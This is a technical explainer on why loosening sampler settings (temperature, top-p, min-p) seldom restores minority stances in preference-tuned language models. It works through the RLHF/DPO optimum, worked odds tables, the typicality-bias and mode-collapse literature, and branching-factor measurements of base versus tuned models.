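# Why wider top-p, min-p and temperature settings rarely bring back minority positions in preference-tuned language models

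## How a language model draws its next word, and where a position enters

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and a separate rule, the sampler, draws one of them. Most software for running these models lets the user adjust the sampler. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and cutoffs such as top-p and min-p discard unlikely candidates before the draw. Looser settings make the text more varied, so they are an obvious thing to try when a chatbot keeps taking the same side of a contested question. Preference tuning is one cause of this one-sidedness. In this part of training, developers raise the probability of the answers that raters (or a program standing in for raters) prefer, which can leave nearly all the probability on one position.

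### From scores to probabilities

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that stands before it. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write this as

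$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Each token the sampler draws becomes part of the context for all later tokens, so an early word can steer the rest of the answer.

The network's raw output at each step is one number per vocabulary entry, the logit, which can be positive or negative and has no upper limit. The softmax function turns the logits $u_1,\dots,u_V$ into probabilities:

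$$p_i=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Since an exponential is never zero, softmax gives every token some probability. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that this includes tokens that would be unrealistic continuations. So in principle no answer is impossible, however much training has lowered its probability.

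In this example, a toy model answers the question "Should voting be compulsory?" and can start its answer with only five words. All the probabilities are invented. Each of the last four columns of the table shows the probabilities from the third column after applying one sampler setting. A dash marks a word that the setting has removed.

| First word | Logit | Probability | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 |
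|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4.16 | 64% | 42.4% | 76.2% | 68.1% | 64.6% |
| Compulsory | 3.00 | 20% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Voting | 2.30 | 10% | 16.8% | – | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| It | 1.61 | 5% | 11.8% | – | – | 5.1% |
| No | 0.00 | 1% | 5.3% | – | – | – |

### Temperature and the cutoffs

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the total is 1 again:

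$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T=2$ the power is one half, so the calculation takes the square root of each probability. "Yes" falls from 64% to 42.4% and "No" rises from 1% to 5.3%. At $T=0.5$ the calculation squares the probabilities, and "Yes" rises to 88.6%. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

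A cutoff works differently. It picks a set $S$ of tokens to keep, gives all others a probability of zero, and divides what remains by the total probability of $S$:

$$p'_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in S}p_j}\ \text{ if } i\in S,\qquad p'_i=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The cutoffs differ only in how they choose $S$. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. An early example is the story generator in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), which drew from the 10 most likely candidates. With $k=2$, the toy model can open only with "Yes" or "Compulsory".

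Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$. With $p=0.9$, three words stay, because the first two sum to 84% and the third brings the total to 94%. The set can shrink to a single token when one continuation is nearly certain and grow to hundreds when many are about equally likely.

Min-p, from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, measures each token against the leader. It keeps every token with

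$$p_i\ge p_{\text{base}}\times p_{\max},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the top token's probability and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the setting, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. In the table the bar stands at 0.05 × 64% = 3.2%, so four words clear it and "No" doesn't. The bar rises when the model is confident. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that defines a rainbow by the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, where their model gave "light" 98.3%. A temperature of 3 cut "light" to 34.4% and lifted a crowd of other words. Top-p still admitted "water" and "moisture" after that, while min-p left only "light" and "sunlight".

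Cutoffs discard improbable tokens because sampling them can make text incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Drawing from the full distribution produced an incoherent passage about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attribute this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very improbable, which together have too much probability. If bad tokens have a combined probability of just 1% at each step, a 200-token passage has about an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the model then has to continue from the mistake. A cutoff removes tokens based on probability alone, so it can discard sensible words that training has made rare along with nonsensical ones.

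Users often combine temperature with one or more cutoffs, and software differs in which it applies first. vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models, applies temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. Another engine, llama.cpp, applies the cutoffs first and temperature last by default, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual page, which lists defaults of 0.8 for temperature, 40 for top-k, 0.95 for top-p and 0.05 for min-p. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) notes that the order affects which tokens top-p and min-p keep, but not which tokens top-k keeps. He also finds that the default temperatures of vendors and engines mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0, so many systems leave the model's distribution as it is or sharpen it slightly by default.

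### Entropy

Entropy puts a single number on how spread out a distribution is. The usual formula, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

with the result in bits. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For a 50/50 choice, each half contributes 0.5 × 1, and the entropy is exactly 1 bit. For a 98/2 choice the likely outcome contributes 0.98 × 0.029 and the unlikely one 0.02 × 5.64, which comes to about 0.14 bits. The second choice still has two possible outcomes, but it has lost most of its uncertainty.

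The five first words in the table have an entropy of about 1.5 bits, more than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. Most of that is uncertainty about how the answer begins rather than which side it takes.

### What happens to a model after pre-training

A base model is trained only to predict text, using a very large collection of it. Given the question "Should voting be compulsory?", it may answer, add another exam question, or continue as a newspaper column. The probabilities it gives to possible next words roughly reflect what tends to follow such a sentence in the training text. Developers then train the model in several further stages to make it an assistant.

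The first is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is more training in text prediction, but on example answers of the kind the developer wants. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chatbots, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had 40 contractors write example answers. They then trained OpenAI's base model GPT-3 to imitate these, using about 13,000 prompts. SFT gives the model examples of good answers but no explicit signal that any other answer is worse.

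Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that signal. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score, and then adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning so that its answers scored higher. A common assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the answers' scores, so a lead of 2 points corresponds to winning 88% of comparisons. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from the SFT model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the human judgements used in this process as noisy and potentially heterogeneous, but the standard recipe fits a single reward function to them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences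 came from "mostly our labelers and researchers", and they left for later work how such models behave on inputs where people disagree about the right behaviour, which include questions like compulsory voting.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), described by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight. The preference in a pair need not come from a person. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), part of the DPO data for the open model OLMo 3 consists of 125,000 pairs in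 which a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one.

Developers combine these stages in different ways. OLMo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is correct. Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage (*Represented but misread*, 2026). Because of this variation, "tuned model" below means any model that has been through preference tuning by RLHF, DPO or a related method, usually after SFT.

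### Where a position enters

The model assigns probabilities to tokens, and the sampler applies rules for choosing among them. Neither contains anything like an opinion, so to talk about positions we need to add another layer of description.

An answer's stance is the position it takes on a contested question, whatever words it uses. "Yes, it should", "Compulsory voting strengthens democracy" and "It ought to be a duty, like jury service" all express the same stance. Real answers can also hedge or decline to choose, but to keep the arithmetic simple, each answer in the running example favors either yes or no.

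The stance mass of yes is then the total probability of all the answers, in any wording, that come down on the side of yes:

$$M(\text{yes}\mid x)=\sum_{y\,:\,\text{stance}(y)=\text{yes}}P(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ runs over every possible answer. The table gives only first words, so finding the stance mass of no takes one more set of invented numbers. Suppose that an answer which opens with "No" always argues for no, and one which opens with "Yes" never does. Of the answers that open with "Compulsory", 2% turn out to be against, and of those that open with "Voting" or "It", 4%. The stance mass of no is then

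$$0.01\times1+0.20\times0.02+0.10\times0.04+0.05\times0.04=0.02.$$

So this model gives 98% of its probability to yes and 2% to no, and half of that 2% reaches no by way of openings that don't contain the word. Let this be the tuned model, and let the base model it came from split 50/50 between the two stances. Over stances, tuning has taken the entropy from 1 bit to 0.14. (Real base models need not be balanced, on this question or any other.)

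"No" is a minority stance here, meaning that the tuned model gives it much less probability than the most likely stance. The term describes the model's probabilities rather than public opinion, so "no" would still be the model's minority stance even if most citizens in a country opposed compulsory voting.

A stance-deciding token is one whose choice largely settles which stance the rest of the answer will take. In an answer that opens with "Yes" or "No", it is the first word. In one that opens with "Compulsory voting", a later word such as "strengthens" or "violates" may decide the stance. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from arithmetic, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model works through a word problem about the price of football gear. At one position the model's most likely token was 20, and continuing with the most likely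 token at each step led to the correct total of 115. Replacing 20 with 30 and continuing the same way gave 105. Stances on voting aren't simply right or wrong as these totals are, but the mechanism is the same, because the text that follows a token is conditional on it.

The form of a question affects how easily a researcher can measure a model's stance. A forced-choice question asks for a single option label, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, so the researcher can read the model's leaning from the probabilities of those two tokens without sampling any text. In a free-text answer, the stance may appear in the first word or the fourth sentence, so estimating a stance's total probability requires sampling many answers and classifying each one. If the model argues for no 2% of the time, a batch of 50 answers has a 36% chance of containing none that do. The same model can also give a stance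 one probability as a multiple-choice label and another in essays. For simplicity, the toy model here gives yes 98% and no 2% in both forms.

Sampler settings affect a model's stance only by changing how likely each token is to be drawn. Raising the temperature makes "No" more likely, along with every other unlikely word, and a top-p or min-p cutoff keeps or removes it based on its probability, regardless of its meaning. If a tuned model answers "Yes" 98 times out of 100, can a user bring back "No" with these settings, without changing the prompt or the training?

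## How preference tuning shrinks the less preferred position

How often a user can get "No" by changing the sampling settings depends on how much probability "No" still has after tuning. For the most common training objective, a short calculation gives this probability. The calculation assumes perfect training, which no real model gets, but it explains how a modest majority among raters can become near-certainty in a model.

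### The objective and its solution

RLHF starts from a reference model, usually the SFT model, and searches for a new model $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

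$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. All of this applies to one question at a time, so the formulas omit the question $x$.

The derivation of the best possible $\pi$ is in the appendix of a paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

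$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With this substitution the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so we can improve the objective only by reducing the divergence from $\pi^*$, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Lambert, in slides for a course on RLHF, calls $\pi^*$ the reward-tilted reference because it multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results. He adds that this solution holds only when training includes the KL penalty, which not all reinforcement learning on language models does.

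For two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\times e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}.$$

The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with their reward gap divided by $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ magnifies the gap. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. With $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, the higher-reward answer ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

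### From a split among raters to a split in the model

The rewards come from raters' choices. Under the assumption in the previous section, known as the Bradley–Terry model, a share $p$ of raters prefers $a$ to $b$ when the reward gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A reward model that fits the raters perfectly has exactly this gap. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, substitute it into the optimum and find that $\pi^*(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to the alternative. As odds, this is

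$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

The result covers DPO as well, because DPO has the same optimum as RLHF.

Slocum and colleagues report that $\beta$ typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If $\beta=0.1$, the reference model gives yes and no equal probability, and 80% of raters prefer yes, then the raters' odds of 4 to 1 become model odds of $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576 to 1. The probability of the minority answer falls to about 0.000095%. If only 60% of raters prefer yes, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the probability of the minority answer falls to about 1.7%.

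The next table shows the model's odds for these two splits and for a near-tie, all starting from equal reference odds. The $\beta=1$ column is for comparison, since that value is far above the usual range.

| Split among raters | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 1.08 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | about 3,000 to 1 |
| 60/40 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| 80/20 | 4 to 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

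Slocum and colleagues write that where people have no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal model would still choose one of them nearly all the time. That is right for a 52/48 split at $\beta=0.01$, but at $\beta=0.1$ the model would choose the less popular synonym 31% of the time. With an exact tie, tuning wouldn't change the reference odds.

The toy model from the previous section, which gives 98% to yes and 2% to no, fits this pattern closely. Starting from 50/50 with $\beta=0.1$, tuning produces that split when only 59.6% of raters prefer yes.

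Tuning multiplies the reference model's odds by the same factor even when they are unequal. If the reference model had favoured no by 9 to 1, the same 60/40 majority for yes would still make the tuned model favour yes by about 6.4 to 1.

Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two options, provided that one set of scores can describe the raters' preferences, which rules out circular preferences. They imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With $\beta=0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the formula gives the minimum wage a probability of about 99.996% and education and job training about 0.004%.

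These results apply to individual answers. They also apply to stance mass if all the yes answers share one reward and all the no answers share another. In practice, rewards also depend on accuracy, tone and length, so a well-written "no" can score higher than a clumsy "yes".

### Shrunk but not deleted

The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive for any finite reward, so the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model does, including the minority stance. In the 60/40 case, a user who samples repeatedly would see that stance about once in 59 answers. In the 80/20 case, they would see it about once in a million, which for most purposes is the same as never.

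The one exception is when raters are unanimous. The reward gap $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 100%, so unanimity implies an infinite gap and a probability of exactly zero for the losing answer. In practice, models don't reach this limit, because reward scores are finite and training stops after a finite number of steps.

Researchers often add the KL penalty partly as a safeguard against mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few of the outputs it could produce. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use it together with an entropy bonus and discuss both in that role. Slocum and colleagues, on the other hand, name the KL penalty as the cause of the lost diversity. These positions are easier to reconcile after splitting the penalty into its two parts:

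$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)-\beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the new model, so this part of the penalty rewards spreading out. $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the new model often produces answers that are improbable under the reference. The standard objective gives both the same weight. Slocum and colleagues let the entropy have its own weight, $\alpha$, and derive a second optimum, proportional to

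$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta=0.1$ gives the earlier result. With $\alpha=0.2$, the 80/20 split gives odds of $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1. With $\alpha=1$, the exponent on the raters' odds is 1, so a model with equal reference odds answers yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time. Soft Preference Learning is a training method based on this.

The entropy part of the penalty protects minority stances, but at the usual settings its weight is a tenth or less of what proportional representation would need. Raising $\beta$ itself to 1 would also carry the raters' odds over unchanged, but the cross-entropy term would then hold the new model much closer to the reference, and the developer would lose much of the training's intended effect.

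### When the target itself has one peak

GX-Chen and colleagues argue from the same optimum that the direction of the KL divergence explains less of the loss of diversity than many researchers had thought. A model fitted in the "reverse" direction, the one used above, tends to settle on one peak of its target and ignore the others, while a model fitted in the "forward" direction tends to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this difference arises mainly when the fitted distribution is too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two humps. A flexible enough model can match a two-peaked target in either direction. If the trained model has one peak, that may be because the objective specified a target with only one.

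They identify two ways this happens. The first is that with a small $\beta$, even slight differences in reward leave one answer with nearly all the probability, as in the cases above. The second occurs when two answers have the same reward. The exponential factor is then the same for both, so their odds stay where the reference model put them, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model favours "yes" over "no" by 50 to 1 and the rewards are neutral between the two stances, the odds are still 50 to 1 after training.

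When the answer with the higher reward is also the rarer one under the reference model, which answer is more likely after tuning depends on $\beta$. In one of their simulations, an answer with reward 0.75 had a reference probability of about 1.7%, and one with reward 1.0 had about 0.26%. The two are equally likely after tuning at $\beta\approx0.132$. At $\beta=0.1$, the second answer is only 1.8 times as likely as the first, so both keep a substantial share of the probability. At $\beta=0.01$, it is about 10 billion times as likely.

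A KL-regularised objective can produce more than one peak, though. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward that is positive for outputs the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. The optimum is then exactly the intended mixture of two peaks. Preference tuning lacks such a reward because raters judge answers one comparison at a time and don't see how often the model already gives each one.

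To test the argument on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. All but one of the ordinary training runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was more likely before training. When they modified the reward to give a bonus to good answers with a low reference probability, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

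The second result supports the claim that the target matters even when training stops before reaching it. The first result fits that claim less well. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting odds, and the less likely number should never have overtaken the other. But if only most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, some must have ended on 2, so something in the training process was adding to the concentration.

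### Collapse from maximising the average reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a candidate. They look at the path that training takes and leave the KL penalty aside at first, so the objective is just the average reward. An outcome's contribution to that average is its reward times its current probability, so outcomes that are already common have more influence on the next update. In an idealised model of training, the log-odds of outcomes $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

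$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$, meaning its reward minus the current average.

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are good answers for yes, 20% are good answers for no, and the other 50% are useless. Good answers earn a reward of 1 and useless ones earn 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and every good answer has an advantage of 0.5. Multiplying each stance's share by this advantage gives 0.15 for yes and 0.10 for no, so yes pulls ahead at a rate of 0.05 even though both stances earn the same reward. Its larger share also gives it a larger update at the next step. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop that inevitably leads to collapse.

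Their equation suggests that the loop weakens when stances are equally rewarded. As training removes the useless answers, the average reward approaches 1 and both advantages approach zero. If yes and no were the only outcomes and had equal rewards, there would be no drift. If the rewards are unequal, however, the average reward keeps rising until the better-rewarded stance has all the probability.

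In their experiments, the effect appeared in a simple grid world with four equally good regions. A standard reinforcement learning method settled on one region despite an entropy bonus. Dividing each outcome's reward by its current frequency led the model to cover all four. This is clean evidence about the algorithm, but the experiment didn't involve raters or stances.

Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. This is consistent with the formula for the optimum, where the odds favouring the preferred position grow without limit as the penalty vanishes ($\beta$ approaching zero) but stay finite with a penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, however, the optimal odds for an 80/20 split already exceed a million to 1.

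### Typicality bias

The explanations so far take the raters' preferences as given. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper best known for a prompting method, locates part of the problem in the preferences themselves. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes that annotators tend to favour familiar, predictable text, in line with psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and find easily processed statements more credible. It calls this typicality bias and models the reward as

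$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the entropy weight above) is the strength of the bias. The paper also includes a noise term. With this reward, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive bias makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the reference distribution as a low temperature would. Among answers of equal quality, the most typical one gains probability relative to the others.

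The evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an error of 0.07. This is quite firm evidence that typicality correlates with ratings. It is less certain that familiarity itself causes the higher ratings, because a more predictable answer may also be clearer, and answers with equal correctness scores can still differ in quality. The estimates also use the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be used directly in $\gamma$.

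For contested questions, the effect depends on how each stance's probability is spread over different wordings. Suppose a reference model puts 50% of its probability on one stock yes answer and 5% on each of ten no answers. Setting $\gamma=2$ squares each probability. Before rescaling, yes gets 0.25 and no gets ten times 0.0025, or 0.025. The even split has become 10 to 1, although raters preferred the more familiar wording, not either stance.

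### How far real training follows the theory

A model hasn't reached $\pi^*$ after a normal training run. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory mainly concerns the final optimum, and they don't measure how far their trained models are from it. One of their experiments suggests that the distance can be large. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model and measured how many functionally distinct answers it gave to a set of creative questions. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm, with standard errors of about 0.25. The variety of word sequences went up. These weren't questions of opinion, but a model near a million-to-one concentration would be unlikely to keep this much variety.

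Missing the optimum can also leave a model less diverse than the optimum would be. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this can happen when no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the ideal target and training must choose among the models it can reach. If $\beta$ is small enough, any advantage in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the base model. Suppose that one reachable model keeps both of two good answers, is valid 98% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the base model. Another keeps only one good answer, is valid 99% of the time and has a divergence of 3. The second model scores higher when $\beta$ is below 0.005, even if the ideal model would have kept both answers and always been valid.

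Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, also argue that reinforcement learning makes the model concentrate on some high-probability regions of the target and neglect others, because of the reverse direction of the KL divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this explanation insufficient. The disagreement depends on whether a large language model is flexible enough to match its target. It probably is for a two-way split on a single question, but the same parameters also have to handle every other prompt, so limits on its flexibility may still matter.

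The formula also assumes that the share of raters who prefer each stance is known for every question. In practice, raters compare answers to a limited set of prompts, which may not include a given political question. The reward model then has to extrapolate from other comparisons, and even small errors in the reward gap have large effects. For a 60/40 split, the correct gap is 0.405. At $\beta=0.1$, the minority stance keeps 12% of the probability if the reward model's gap is 0.2, but only 0.25% if it is 0.6. If the gap is −0.1, the raters' minority stance becomes the more likely one, by 2.7 to 1. The 1.7% in the worked case is therefore better read as an illustration of scale than as a prediction for any particular question.

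Finally, some of the diversity that preference tuning removes is worth losing. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they use, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If every rater would prefer the same answer on reflection but one in five clicks the wrong button, the data show an 80/20 split, and a model that gives the better answer almost every time has filtered out the mistakes. Real disagreement, for example over compulsory voting, can produce the same 80/20 split, and the standard reward model, which is trained only on the comparisons, assigns the same reward gap in both cases.

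## Token entropy before and after tuning

The formula for the optimum describes only an ideally tuned model, so finding out how much probability an actual model still gives a minority stance requires measurement. Most published measurements average a model's uncertainty over every token it writes. A few cover only the token that gives the answer, which is more relevant to a stance.

### The branching factor

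Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base and tuned versions of several open models using a quantity they call the branching factor. They picture text generation as a walk through a tree in which every possible next token is a branch. Real trees of this kind are irregular, with dozens of plausible tokens at one step and a single one at the next. The branching factor is the number of branches per step that a perfectly regular tree would need to contain the same total uncertainty. If answers are $N$ tokens long and have a total entropy of $H$, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2, then

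$$B=e^{H/N}.$$

A set of $e^H$ equally likely answers has an entropy of $H$, and a regular tree with $B$ branches at each of $N$ steps has $B^N$ endpoints. Setting $e^H = B^N$ gives the branching factor, $B = e^{H/N}$. A branching factor of 1 means the model always writes the same text, and 2 means it is, on average, as uncertain about each token as it would be about a fair coin toss.

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so Yang and colleagues estimated $H/N$ from 50 sampled answers per prompt, using temperature 1.0 and a top-p cutoff of 0.9. For short answers, they calculated the entropy at each step exactly from the probabilities left after the cutoff. For long answers, they averaged $-\ln p$ over the sampled tokens, which took less compute and approaches the average entropy as a text gets longer. When they checked this substitute on an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, it became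 usable after about 20 tokens.

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in two sizes each on exam questions, news writing, story writing, writing with banned words, and prompts made of random characters. The tuned models' branching factors were typically two to five times lower than those of their base models. At the start of an answer, the gap was often close to tenfold, for example a fall from about 12 to 1.2. Tuning affected the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer goes on, in both base and tuned models.

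The gap varies, though. On science and mathematics exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a branching factor of 1.31 before tuning and 1.28 after. A worked answer leaves few sensible continuations for either model, and the lower temperature removes much of the base model's extra spread in token probabilities.

Yang and colleagues also warn that their absolute values are lower bounds. The estimates kept rising as the number of samples increased from 4 to 64, because a small batch misses rare continuations. Ratios between a base model and its tuned version are more reliable, since the two share a vocabulary and have similar errors.

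### Which training stage narrows the distribution

These comparisons measure the combined effect of all the training stages. OLMo 2, a family of open models, includes a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage, so Yang and colleagues could measure each stage's effect on story writing separately. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO reduced it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%.

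In the same measurement on public checkpoints from RLHFlow, an open project for reproducing RLHF, the branching factor fell 42% with SFT, from 4.05 to 2.35, and then about 8% with DPO, to 2.17. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method often used for RLHF, also ended at 2.17. An iterative version of DPO, which keeps collecting preferences on the model's latest answers, avoided part of the loss.

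In another model, most of the entropy loss occurred during DPO. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, on 200 questions. Average per-token entropy was 1.175 in the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. SFT removed about 10% of the original entropy and DPO another 24%.

Studies that compare whole answers instead of token probabilities are just as mixed. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) scores a set of answers by how surprising each one is after the earlier ones, and in OLMo 2 7B this score fell at every stage, from base to SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that go through the same three stages. Think lost most of its diversity at SFT, and Instruct at DPO. According to the paper, DPO could remove little from Think because SFT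 had already removed so much.

So it would be wrong to blame preference tuning for all of the narrowing, since the odds it starts from may already be lopsided.

### The cutoff and the average

The fall from 12 to 1.2 is weak evidence about what happens to a minority stance, because of how Yang and colleagues measured it.

They calculated the entropy after a top-p cutoff of 0.9. In the toy model, that cutoff removes "It" and "No" and leaves three first words, which count as about 2.3 effective choices. If more training lowered "No" from 1% to one in a million and gave the difference to "It", the cutoff would keep the same three words in the same proportions, and the step would still count as 2.3 effective choices. The loss of information is worse on a forced-choice question. Once the leading option has 90% or more, the cutoff removes everything else and the entropy is exactly zero. A 98/2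 split and a split of 999,999 to 1 both give a branching factor of 1, although a user who samples from the full distribution would see the minority answer 20,000 times as often with the 98/2 split.

This also limits what Yang and colleagues can infer from their result. They argue that decoding settings have weak effects on tuned models because few candidate tokens remain to cut. Their measurement supports the claim that few tokens make up the top 90% of the probability, but it doesn't cover the tokens just outside, where a user who loosens the cutoff hopes to find alternatives. *The Alignment Tax* avoids top-p but has a similar limit, since it calculates entropy from only the ten most likely tokens at each step.

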